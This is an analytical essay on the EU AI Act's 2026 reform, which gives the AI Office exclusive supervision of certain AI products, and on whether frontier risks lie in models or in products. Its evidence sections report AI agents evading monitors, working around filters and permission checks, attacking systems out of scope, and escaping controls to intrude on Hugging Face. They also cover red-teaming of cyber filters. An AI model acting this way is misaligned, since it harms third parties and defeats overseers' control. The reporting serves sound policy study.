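# Whether one supervisor for AI models and products strengthens oversight of frontier AI risks

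## Who supervises AI models and AI products in the European Union

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes effect in stages, and places duties on the companies that build or sell AI and the organisations that use it. Most EU product law is enforced by national authorities, but the Union enforces the Act centrally for a large share of the most capable AI. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been the only authority that can enforce the Act against most products whose maker also built the general-purpose AI model inside them. The Commission was already the sole enforcer of the Act's rules for the models themselves.

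The change matters most for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) and for the chatbots and software agents that their makers sell. The Act imposes extra duties for "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to these models, such as a model helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Supporters of a single supervisor expect it to use what it learns about a model when it supervises the product, and to spare companies up to 27 national interpretations of one law. Critics worry that companies will find a single office easier to influence, and that no other authority will catch what it misses. The division of powers they are debating is more complicated than the phrase "one supervisor" suggests.

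### One chatbot, two legal objects

ChatGPT is an application with a screen to type into, standing instructions that OpenAI writes and users do not normally see, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as web search. The application runs on a model, which is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output. OpenAI fixed those numbers by training the model on text and other data. OpenAI has replaced the model many times while keeping the application's name. It also sells access to its models to other firms, which build their own applications, so thousands of applications can run on the same model.

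The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, an annotated reprint, gives both legal definitions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. "Product" is a plainer word for an AI system, meaning the whole application, including the model.

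The Act sets different rules for models and products. The provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The rules for products depend on what the product does. The Act bans a few practices. It requires chatbots to let people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers to mark synthetic images, audio and text. High-risk systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or as safety components of regulated goods, must meet a longer list of requirements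 on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

The rules for models and the rules for products are harder to separate in practice than on paper. In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A company breaks the ban if its product could foreseeably produce such images and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, list possible safeguards. Companies can clean the training data and train the model to refuse, which are changes to the model, or add prompt guardrails, content filters and limits on use to the product. A supervisor checking whether a company has complied with this product rule will therefore often have to examine the model as well.

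### The division of powers in 2024

The original Act assigned enforcement for models and products to different authorities. It gave the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models, meaning that only the Commission may supervise them and enforce the rules. It assigned products to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check goods on their own markets and can restrict or withdraw them.

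Under that division alone, OpenAI would answer to the Commission as the maker of a model and to national authorities as the provider of ChatGPT, though most people would regard the two as one thing. The first version of Article 75(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces, addressed this. If the same provider had developed both the model and the system, the AI Office received "powers to monitor and supervise compliance" of the system, together with all the powers of a market surveillance authority.

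That provision does not contain the word "exclusive". A recital in the original Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), did place supervision of these products at Union level to avoid overlap. The intention was therefore fairly clear, but the legal position was somewhat less clear because recitals guide the reading of a law and are not binding. A national authority that wanted to act against ChatGPT on its own market could have argued that nothing in the article stopped it. The article also did not set out how the AI Office would open a case against a product or fine its maker.

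The AI Office already had a limited role in supervising AI products before the 2026 reform. This is easy to forget when people compare the present arrangement with a system of 27 national supervisors. The reform made that role exclusive, expanding it in some areas and reducing it in others.

### What the amended Article 75(1) covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the old paragraph. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" to enforce the AI Act for two partly overlapping groups of products.

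One group consists of same-provider products, which run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider. The new text also covers products and models from different providers that belong to the same undertaking, the EU competition law term for a single economic unit, however many companies it contains. Without this addition, a group could have one subsidiary develop the model and another develop the chatbot, and the two would count as different providers. The test still depends on corporate ties. An investor that holds a stake in a model maker without controlling it would probably count as an outsider, and national authorities would still supervise its products that run on that model.

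Four kinds of same-provider product are exempt and remain under national supervision:

- products related to goods that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in the Act's Annex I, among them medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and aircraft;
- safety components for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, electricity and water supply;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) applies to them;
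- systems for the administration of justice, for example tools that help judges research the law.

The third exception, for police and border authorities, refers to Article 74(6), but in the European Commission's *Article 74* that paragraph concerns financial institutions. The Act deals with police and border systems in a later paragraph of the same article. Read literally, the exception may therefore cover almost nothing. The AI Office's complaints page seems to omit it, since PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found only the other three exceptions there. This matters little today, because few police forces or banks develop general-purpose models, but it shows that the limits of the new competence are still unclear.

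The exception for critical infrastructure matters most for frontier risks. If a model maker sells an agent that helps to run the safety systems of a power grid, the AI Office supervises the model but a national authority supervises the product, even though a failure there would be among the most harmful. The exceptions do not cover a model maker's general chatbot, coding agent or even recruitment tool, which is a high-risk use, so the AI Office supervises these products as well as the model.

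The other group covers any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office supervises these systems regardless of who built the model, so it supervises an assistant inside a social network even if the network rents the model from a competitor. The four exceptions for same-provider products do not apply. The supervisor is one institution, the Commission, but not one team, because other Commission officials enforce the Digital Services Act. According to the recitals, the assessment of such a product starts from the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act requires of the platform, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

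For both groups, the AI Office has exclusive competence over providers but not over most deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. When an employment agency screens applicants with a model maker's recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the model maker and the national authority supervises the agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, still supervises the products those institutions use.

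Five cases show how this sorts out.

| Product | Who supervises its provider | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | Same provider for model and product |
| An outside firm's app on the same model | National market surveillance authority | Different providers; the AI Office still supervises the model |
| An assistant inside a very large platform | AI Office | Platform rule, whoever made the model |
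| A bank's own credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor | If the model is another firm's, the product is outside the AI Office's remit; if it is the bank's own general-purpose model, the third exception applies |
| A medical device with AI in it | National authority for medical devices | Covered by its own EU safety law |

The Commission's slides for the member states, which the Council of the European Union has published, describe much the same division of supervision and add one more category. National authorities continue to supervise products built on "narrow" models, those made for a single kind of task, even when the same company made both the model and the product, unless the product runs inside a very large platform.

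The chatbot and the outside app in the first two rows of the table may run on the same model, offer the same functions and carry the same risk, yet they have different supervisors. If the model maker buys the outside firm, the app moves from a national authority to EU-level supervision. If a company replaces its own model with a rival's, its product moves to a national authority. Under Article 75(1), it is unclear who supervises a product that sends some requests to the company's own model and others to a rival's. The legislators drew the boundary by ownership, which is easier to check than risk but only loosely related to it. Any benefit of joint supervision therefore reaches only some of the products through which people use frontier models.

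### How fast the change came

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reshapes Enforcement*. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The AI Office's exclusive competence applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. That was also the general starting date of the AI Act. Companies had six days between the regulation's entry into force and the start of the new regime.

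The final text differs considerably from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal referred only to the "same provider", not to the same undertaking. It contained one exception, for goods with their own safety laws, while the final text has four. It did not limit the AI Office's role towards deployers. It would also have let the Commission define its own enforcement powers later, in an implementing act, but the Parliament and the Council wrote those powers into the law.

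They also changed who does the testing. A few high-risk products need an independent check before they may be sold, and the AI Office is now responsible for that check on products in its remit. The draft would have let the Commission carry out these checks itself or pass them to notified bodies, the testing organisations that national authorities approve, but the final text requires it to pass them on. The official who might later bring a case against such a product will therefore not usually have tested it.

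The AI Office has its new competence, but much of the law it is supposed to enforce with it does not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated goods. The ban on generating intimate images takes effect on 2 December 2026, which is also the deadline for providers of generative products that were already on the market to mark their output. For now, the AI Office can hold product makers mainly to the older prohibitions and the transparency rules. None of these has much to do with cyberattacks or other systemic risks, for which the duties apply to the model. Autumn 2026 is very early to look for results of joint supervision.

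### The Commission's reasons

The Commission gave its reasons briefly in the proposal's recitals. In Recital 14, on same-provider products, it wrote that it aimed to strengthen the governance of systems built on general-purpose models, and that this made it "necessary to clarify the role of the AI Office". Recital 15 concerns platforms. The Commission already supervises the largest ones under the Digital Services Act, and it wanted to exercise its powers under both laws, and over the models inside the platforms, coherently.

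The European Union's legislators gave slightly fuller reasons in the corresponding recitals of the final regulation, 31 and 32. They cited "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and the products' reach and impact, and for platforms they added the potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". In recital 31 they also described the change as a refinement of an exclusive competence that the AI Office already had, though the 2024 article does not clearly support that description.

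The real argument stands in a less prominent place, the financial statement annexed to the proposal. There the European Commission made several claims that are worth keeping apart, because they rest on different mechanisms:

- Evaluating models and supervising products in one office would create synergies and a fuller understanding of the products and their risks.
- A single authority would reduce the danger of conflicting interpretations and of diverging national action against the same product.
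- Companies would deal with one regulator instead of several.
- Scarce expertise would gather in one place, and national authorities, which struggle to hire specialists, could concentrate on the remaining products.

Only the first of these is specific to frontier risks. It is the claim that people who have tested a model know something that helps them judge the product, and that they will use it. The claim about expertise supports it indirectly, provided that the AI Office does assemble the specialists. Consistency may help or harm safety, depending on whether the single interpretation is good. The convenience of dealing with one regulator benefits companies, but it is not evidence that oversight will be stronger. That benefit is legitimate in a package whose declared purpose was simplification, and which the Commission estimated would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million as a whole.

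The claims also differ in how much they depend on exclusivity. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office already had a market surveillance authority's powers over products built on a model from the same provider. It could in principle have used its knowledge of the model to supervise the product without excluding other authorities, although it lacked a clear procedure for doing so. Exclusivity removes those other authorities, which secures a single interpretation of the rules and gives companies a single counterpart. It also raises the main worry, that no national authority can take over a case if the AI Office does nothing. A national authority can only ask the Office to look into a suspected breach. The Commission combined two separate arguments, one for supervising models and products together and one for making the AI Office their sole supervisor.

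### No impact assessment

The Commission normally accompanies major legislation with an impact assessment, a study that compares policy options and their likely effects. It did not make one for the Omnibus. It called the amendments technical and wrote that "there are no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

That is hard to dispute for some parts of the package, such as corrected cross-references, but it is not convincing for Article 75. The Commission could have compared its plan with at least three others: the 2024 arrangement with a proper procedure added, a system in which national authorities may act when the AI Office declines to, and separate supervisors with a duty to share their findings. The Parliament and the Council then made choices of this kind when they added exceptions and left supervision of most deployers to national authorities.

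The Commission published a staff working document setting out its reasoning for the legislation, the views of stakeholders and the expected savings. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn, and it questioned small businesses separately. According to the Commission, respondents agreed in wanting the digital rules to be simpler to apply. That preference has little bearing on whether one office will notice a dangerous model sooner than two would. For expertise beyond the consultations, the Commission "mainly relied on its own internal analysis".

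The Commission also did not set a measure that would settle the question later. The financial statement lists two performance indicators: the number of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, and the number of providers that ask to join its regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under supervision. The AI Office could do well on both without finding any faults. The Commission intends to evaluate the new provisions in August 2029, together with the rest of the Act.

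A better yardstick would ask four things of the arrangement.

One test of a single supervisor is whether it finds more problems than separate supervisors would have, including the national authorities that can no longer look for themselves. These problems include dangerous capabilities found in model evaluations and missing filters found in products.

The measure of whether the office acts on faults sooner is the time between finding a fault and changing the product that people use. Finding a fault earlier helps little if the office then waits to act.

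**Does it act consistently?** Supervisors should treat similar products alike, whichever company makes them and wherever in the Union people use them. This test applies equally to the outside app in the table above and the model maker's chatbot.

To stay independent, the AI Office has to be able to decide against the companies it supervises, some of which it deals with every week. It also has to be able to decide against the wishes of the Commission, which it is part of and whose aims include the competitiveness of European industry.

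## Whether frontier risks come from the model or from the product

The Commission's main safety argument for joint supervision is that people who have tested a model will better understand the product built on it. This gives joint supervision an advantage only where someone has to examine both the model and the product to see the risk. If a model evaluation were enough to show how dangerous a chatbot is, a separate product supervisor could read the result and act on it. If the danger lay in the chatbot's design, that supervisor would need to know little about the model.

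In 2026, companies and testers produced useful evidence on whether frontier risks come from the model or from the product. Some ran one model inside different software, and others ran different models inside the same software.

### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic had already split an earlier model this way in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

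The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 work in two steps. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for signs of cyber work. It passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block them. When an exchange is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

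With the safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts. The test used flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed, and it left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because the filters fired on all its cyber tests, which made it perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. How much the same weights help an attacker therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards are on.

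That conclusion depends on the filters working. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to bypass them, and found no method that worked across tasks. In four sessions, its testers obtained a working exploit, but only by combining answers that Fable 5.1 is allowed to give with the work of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. The result still poses a difficulty for any product supervisor, because inspecting one product will not reveal a harm that someone causes by combining two.

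Customers can also use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a tool that searches a firm's code for flaws and proposes repairs for a person to review. Anthropic offers the tool to all its Claude Enterprise customers but vets those who want direct access to the model. The company evidently thinks that a narrow product can make a powerful model safe enough for a wide group of users.

### What the other layers do

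Standing instructions are easy to write and have a measurable effect. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first without instructions and then with a near-final version of the instructions for its claude.ai chatbot. The share of responses that assisted the harm fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. With the instructions, the model refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with none without them.

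The ranking of the models also changed. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 did worse than the four other Claude models tested. Inside the chatbot, it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. A supervisor who had seen only the first set of results would have ranked the products wrongly. Anthropic ran and graded this test itself, though. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Opus 5 also came from questions about illegal drugs, so the results are limited evidence about systemic risks.

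Instructions from a firm that builds on a model can also make the product less honest than what the model maker tested. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knew to be false.

Account checks determine who gets the less restricted version. Without them, the model has only the user's claims to rely on, and Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The checks don't protect against a vetted user who turns out to be malicious.

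Memory can change what a model is able to do. The clearest measurement comes from ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the games in two software set-ups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories.

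| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each set-up and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with OpenAI's features but no reasoning effort beat its own best standard result by 34 points. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

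These are puzzles, and neither score measures danger. But a supervisor testing a model for dangerous capabilities must also choose a set-up, and a poor choice could hide much of what users will get. Comparisons between models can also mislead when the set-ups differ. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the standard set-up. TNW admitted making this comparison itself.

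Tools add to a model's abilities more directly. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in another set-up, the model wrote its own planning and search programs for each game. In a product, tools may also include a web browser, a company's files or a user's accounts, which let the model act on a wrong decision. The maker can limit this danger by restricting what the tools can access.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other layers let through. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring had found rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of the exchanges it covered, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Even if the monitoring stays the same, it can become less effective when the model changes. In a test where a model tries to complete a hidden side task while another model watches, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in up to 22% of attempts, about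 twice the rate of an earlier Claude model. Similarly, OpenAI's system card, quoted at length by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some tests of the monitoring that reads a model's reasoning.

### Tests with the filters off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often tests frontier models with the makers' cyber filters disabled. It wants to know the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks the test would hide this.

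In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike ARC Prize, which had changed the software around the same model, AISI changed the model and kept the challenge the same. The difference in results is hard to explain unless the capability is in the model.

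It is much harder to say what the result means for someone with a ChatGPT subscription. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations: the safeguards were off, the network was small and had no real users, no security team was watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack through a public product. But AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The success rate therefore does not show the most the model can do, or what the public can do with it.

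A test with the filters off measures the danger if the filters fail or someone steals the weights. It also approximates the public risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. AISI found the safety measures of such models largely ineffective, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reported. Product supervision will do little about open-weight models, since the person running the model decides which safeguards to keep.

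Tests of how a model behaves are less stable than tests of what it can do. In September AISI gave three OpenAI models a security exercise inside a simulated internet, again without cyber filters, and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's own test put Sol and Astra in the opposite order. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

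The tests differed, so both results may be right. But a supervisor who had only OpenAI's result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about AISI's situation. OpenAI came close to conceding this a few days after the release, when it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

AISI's exercise shows that the software around a model can influence its behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A product that refused such requests or sent them to a person might have produced a different figure with the same model. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI gave it clearer instructions about which parts of the environment were in scope. AISI also warned that the model may have noticed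 that the environment was a simulation and changed its behaviour as a result.

### Harm before there is a product

The most serious incident of 2026 occurred in July during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, not in a product that people could use. The company's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model running with reduced safeguards. Only OpenAI's staff could use that model, so a supervisor of ChatGPT would not have inspected it.

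OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment means whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended. The dating relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

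AISI had a smaller incident of its own in the same month. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times using seven models, with filters off and internet access enabled. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and records no evidence of resulting harm. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models.

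These incidents are the best evidence against treating frontier risk as a matter of products. The AI Office's new authority over products would not have helped with either. Its older authority over models is the relevant one, but it may be too narrow, because the AI Act's model rules are written for models that a company puts on the market, and it is unclear how they apply to a model that stays in the laboratory.

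But the model did not cause the harm on its own either. In both cases the testers had given it tools, a task and a computing environment. AISI attributed part of the behaviour to its own choices: it left internet access open, gave no instruction against using that access to act on outsiders, and in some runs misconfigured the task so that the agent believed no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own guardrails after the event, but the claim is plausible, and if it is right, the model was more dangerous in testing than it would have been in production. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* accepted that the company must guard against misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model during development as well as before release.

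### Is safety a property of the model?

Researchers disagreed on this question well before these incidents. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on context the model lacks. For example, the text of a phishing email may look like any other business message, with the harm in the link or attachment. They concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be placed outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

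Part of that argument has held up well. Finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it, and a model often cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore uses a rule of thumb that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in readable source code, which defenders usually have. Its filters block the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often lack the source.

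Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) go further in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that rules built around discrete models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents work in real settings. One of their examples is a vending-machine business that Anthropic had Claude run. The business improved considerably in Anthropic's own offices with better models and oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where the model and product were the same but the customers were different, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. If they are right, even a supervisor with full knowledge of the model and product could miss risks that depend on where the product is used, and the AI Office does not supervise most of the organisations that use these products.

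The reply is that dangerous capabilities are a property of the model, whether or not safety is. No choice of filters would have let a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 Sol solve Zero Energy under AISI's conditions, because filters only remove abilities. Better memory and tools might have narrowed the gap, as they did in the puzzle games, but only with a model that could use them. The phishing example is also out of date. In 2024 the main worry was that a model would write one part of an attack and a person would do the rest. The Astra models carried out an entire simulated intrusion, the newer one in a median of 15 hours. A model that carries out a whole attack has much more information about what it is being used for.

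The reply seems right about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about harm. The claim that nobody can judge a model separately from its product would therefore be too strong a premise for joint supervision. AISI judged the Astra models' capabilities without any consumer product, but it could not judge ChatGPT from those results.

### Sorting the risks

Some risks are visible mainly in the model. Evaluators can test the model for the ability to plan a cyberattack or give meaningful help towards a known biological weapon, and for a tendency to exceed its instructions that appears during training. They need good software around the model to bring out its abilities, but they don't need the finished product. Having one supervisor for models and products adds little for these risks, because the Commission was already the only supervisor of the models.

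Other risks are visible mainly in the product. A chatbot may fail to tell people that they are talking to a machine, or a company may give the less restricted version to customers it has not checked. A competent inspector could find such faults without evaluating the model, and a national authority could do this just as well as the AI Office could.

The remaining risks appear only when someone examines the model and the product together. The best-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in it. CAISI first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but further work showed that an attacker could exploit them by also manipulating the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's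 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits a team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents. Specialists in only one of these fields might well have dismissed the flaws.

Joint supervision should help most with risks of this sort. Someone who knows what Mythos 5.1 can do without filters can better judge whether the filters on Fable 5.1 are strong enough. Anthropic itself chose a wider safety margin for those filters because the model's cyber abilities had grown. The same knowledge would help a supervisor judge whether a monitoring system is still effective for the model it monitors.

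However, CAISI managed this without being a supervisor. It had early access to the product, the right specialists and a cooperative company. Its success is evidence for putting both kinds of expertise in one team, but not necessarily for giving one authority all the powers.

Risks from combining a model with other components also arise outside the AI Office's remit. An outside firm that rents a frontier model and adds its own memory, tools and instructions may create a product that is riskier than the model maker's chatbot. In such cases, the people who know the model's abilities and the people who can inspect the tools work for different supervisors.

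## How findings about a model can lead to action against a product

When one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office employs both the people who know the model and the people who can inspect the product. But before it can order a change to a chatbot because of a worrying test result, the AI Office must have a legal basis for obtaining the result, be allowed to use it in another case, and show that the product breaks a rule. The AI Act gives it separate powers over models and products, with different conditions and penalties.

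### The powers over models

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts in 2025, to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework on how they judge and limit serious risks in general, and a Model Report on how they do so for a single model. They send both to the European Commission through a secure platform called EU SEND, along with reports of serious incidents.

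If the documents leave questions open, the Commission can demand more information under Article 91. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles.

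Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can ask for the source code, the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. They can be given all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

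Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk without proving a breach. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market, but it needs evidence that appears to show an infringement. If it later proposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

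### The powers over products

The European Union added Articles 75a to 75d in 2026 to govern cases against products within the AI Office's remit. A case may start from a complaint, a national authority's request or the AI Office's own suspicion. The office can ask questions and carry out inspections before it opens an investigation. It may open one once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

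A company may decline to answer a simple request for information, although a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine, and the office can impose daily penalties until the company replies. The office can also order a company to give access to its product, explain how it works, and keep data that may serve as evidence. Keeping data is useful when a product changes every few weeks, because the version that caused a problem may otherwise be gone before anyone examines it.

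Inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. These powers cover only premises in the EU, so inspectors could visit an American company's office in Dublin but not the San Francisco laboratory where it trains its models.

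The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Otherwise the office sends the company its preliminary findings. After hearing the company's response, the office may decide that the product breaks the Act, order changes and impose a fine. It must notify the national authority before it restricts a product on that authority's market or withdraws it. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the companies' names.

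| | Against the model | Against the product |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Compulsory | Voluntary if simple, compulsory if by decision |
| Testing | Can include all the access that the provider's own staff have, and more, including weights | Access to the product and explanations of it |
| Entering premises | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, within the EU |
| Ground for ordering changes | A breach, or serious concern about a systemic risk | A breach |
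| Interim measures | Express power in urgent cases | None in Articles 75a to 75d, only general market surveillance powers |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

The AI Office can therefore test more deeply in a model case than in a product case, and it can act on a model without proving a breach. In a product case, it can enter buildings and make delay expensive. Having both sets of powers helps if the Office can use what it learns under one when applying the other.

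### A model that makes intimate images

Suppose testers at the AI Office find that a model produces realistic nude images of an identifiable person whenever they phrase the request a certain way, and that the model's maker also sells an image app that runs on it. From 2 December 2026, the ban on generating intimate images without consent covers the app if its purpose is to generate such images, or if it can foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lacks adequate safeguards.

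The legal text of this ban lists a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities" among the things that can make the images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A high success rate over many test attempts would be strong evidence for that part of the case.

A finding about the model would not by itself prove that the app breaks the ban, because according to recital 12, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The AI Office would therefore also have to test the app with its filters running and ask what the company did about earlier reports of misuse. If the filters match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, the app can be lawful even if the model fails every test without them.

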